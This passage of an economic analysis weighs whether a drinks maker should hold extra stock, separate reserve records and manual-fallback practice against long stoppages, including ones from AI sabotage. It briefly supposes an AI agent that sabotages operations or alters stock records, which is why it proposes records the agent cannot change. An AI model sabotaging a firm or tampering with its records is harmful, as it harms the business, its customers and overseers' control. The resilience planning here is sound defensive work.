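These sums are too large for a plant that sells 240,000 bottles a day, since €3 million is €12.50 a bottle. They would suit a bigger company, as Help Net Security reports that critical infrastructure operators in a Palo Alto Networks survey put the cost of unplanned downtime at an average of $288,563 an hour, or nearly $7 million a day. Dividing both the stock and the daily loss by ten is more realistic for the drinks maker. That gives about 42 cents of stock and €1.25 of loss per bottle, and the threshold stays at 6.7%.

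The drinks maker already holds five days of finished drinks, so the extra stock prevents lost sales only if a stoppage lasts more than five days, and it prevents the full five days of lost sales only if the stoppage lasts at least ten. If the extra stock typically prevented just two days of lost sales, the threshold would rise to about 17%.

Stoppages that long seem rare. In the 2026 SANS survey, 34% of organisations had an incident and 72% of incidents caused downtime, so perhaps a quarter of organisations had some downtime from a cyber incident that year. Most of these stoppages were probably short, since the most significant incidents in the Honeywell survey caused 16.2 hours of downtime on average. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites Waterfall's count of just 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, though many victims presumably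 don't report attacks.

Extra stock is therefore hard to justify solely as protection against AI sabotage. It can still be worth the cost if fires, strikes, broken machines and failed suppliers together push the yearly chance of a long stoppage above the threshold.

Soft drinks make a better reserve than juice because they keep much longer. If the firm doubled its stock of juice, each bottle would spend about ten days in the cold store instead of five, long enough to become unsaleable if the store were at 6 °C. The firm should also keep separate records of the reserve, which the agent can't change. Otherwise, it may have to hold back the reserve along with everything else.

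### Who should pay

The drinks maker pays for the stock, but some of the benefit goes to others. Suppose half of the €3 million daily loss falls on shops with empty shelves. The stock then saves the drinks maker only €7.5 million per stoppage, so the yearly chance of a stoppage at which the stock is worth buying doubles to about 13%. If the real chance is 10%, the stock costs €1 million a year and saves the firm and the shops together an average of €1.5 million. The firm's share of that saving is only €750,000, so it sensibly decides not to buy the stock.

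If the shops paid between €250,000 and €750,000 a year, both sides would be better off. One large supermarket chain could agree to this in its supply contract, but ten smaller chains would find it harder because each would prefer the other nine to pay.

Governments can step in where that happens. The conditions CSIS proposes for contracts and grants would put some of the cost on taxpayers, and the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition wants better funding for operators that can't afford protection. Insurers and courts may also push firms to prepare. Crowell & Moring notes that the US guidance isn't binding but could raise what regulators, insurers and judges expect of a firm after an incident.

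A firm that replaced its dispatchers with an AI keeps the savings on wages, so it should normally pay for its own manual fallback. Customers should contribute to reserves that mainly protect them. Public money is easiest to justify for water, medicine and basic food, because the people a shortage would harm have no contract through which to pay for protection.

### When manual skills fade

Manual fallback depends on skills that people lose once an AI does the work. A dispatcher who hasn't planned a route for three years will be slow, and a new one may never have learned. Some plants already depend on very few people. In the SANS survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or put operations at severe risk. Infosecurity Magazine adds that 33% were deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages. This may help in normal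 weeks but leave fewer people who can work without it.

Simpler tools partly answer the objection. Placing the standing order for bottles takes no skill, and a fixed reorder rule did better than two of the four AI models in the STOCKTAKE purchasing simulation. The firm needs human skill mostly for exceptions, such as a broken truck or a tank that won't drain.

Practice can maintain those skills at a modest cost. If the drinks maker ran one eight-hour shift each quarter without its AI systems, and output fell by 10% during those shifts, it would lose 32,000 bottles a year out of nearly 88 million. Wages for people the firm wouldn't otherwise need would probably cost much more than the lost bottles. At least one of the shifts should take place while the most experienced dispatcher is on holiday.
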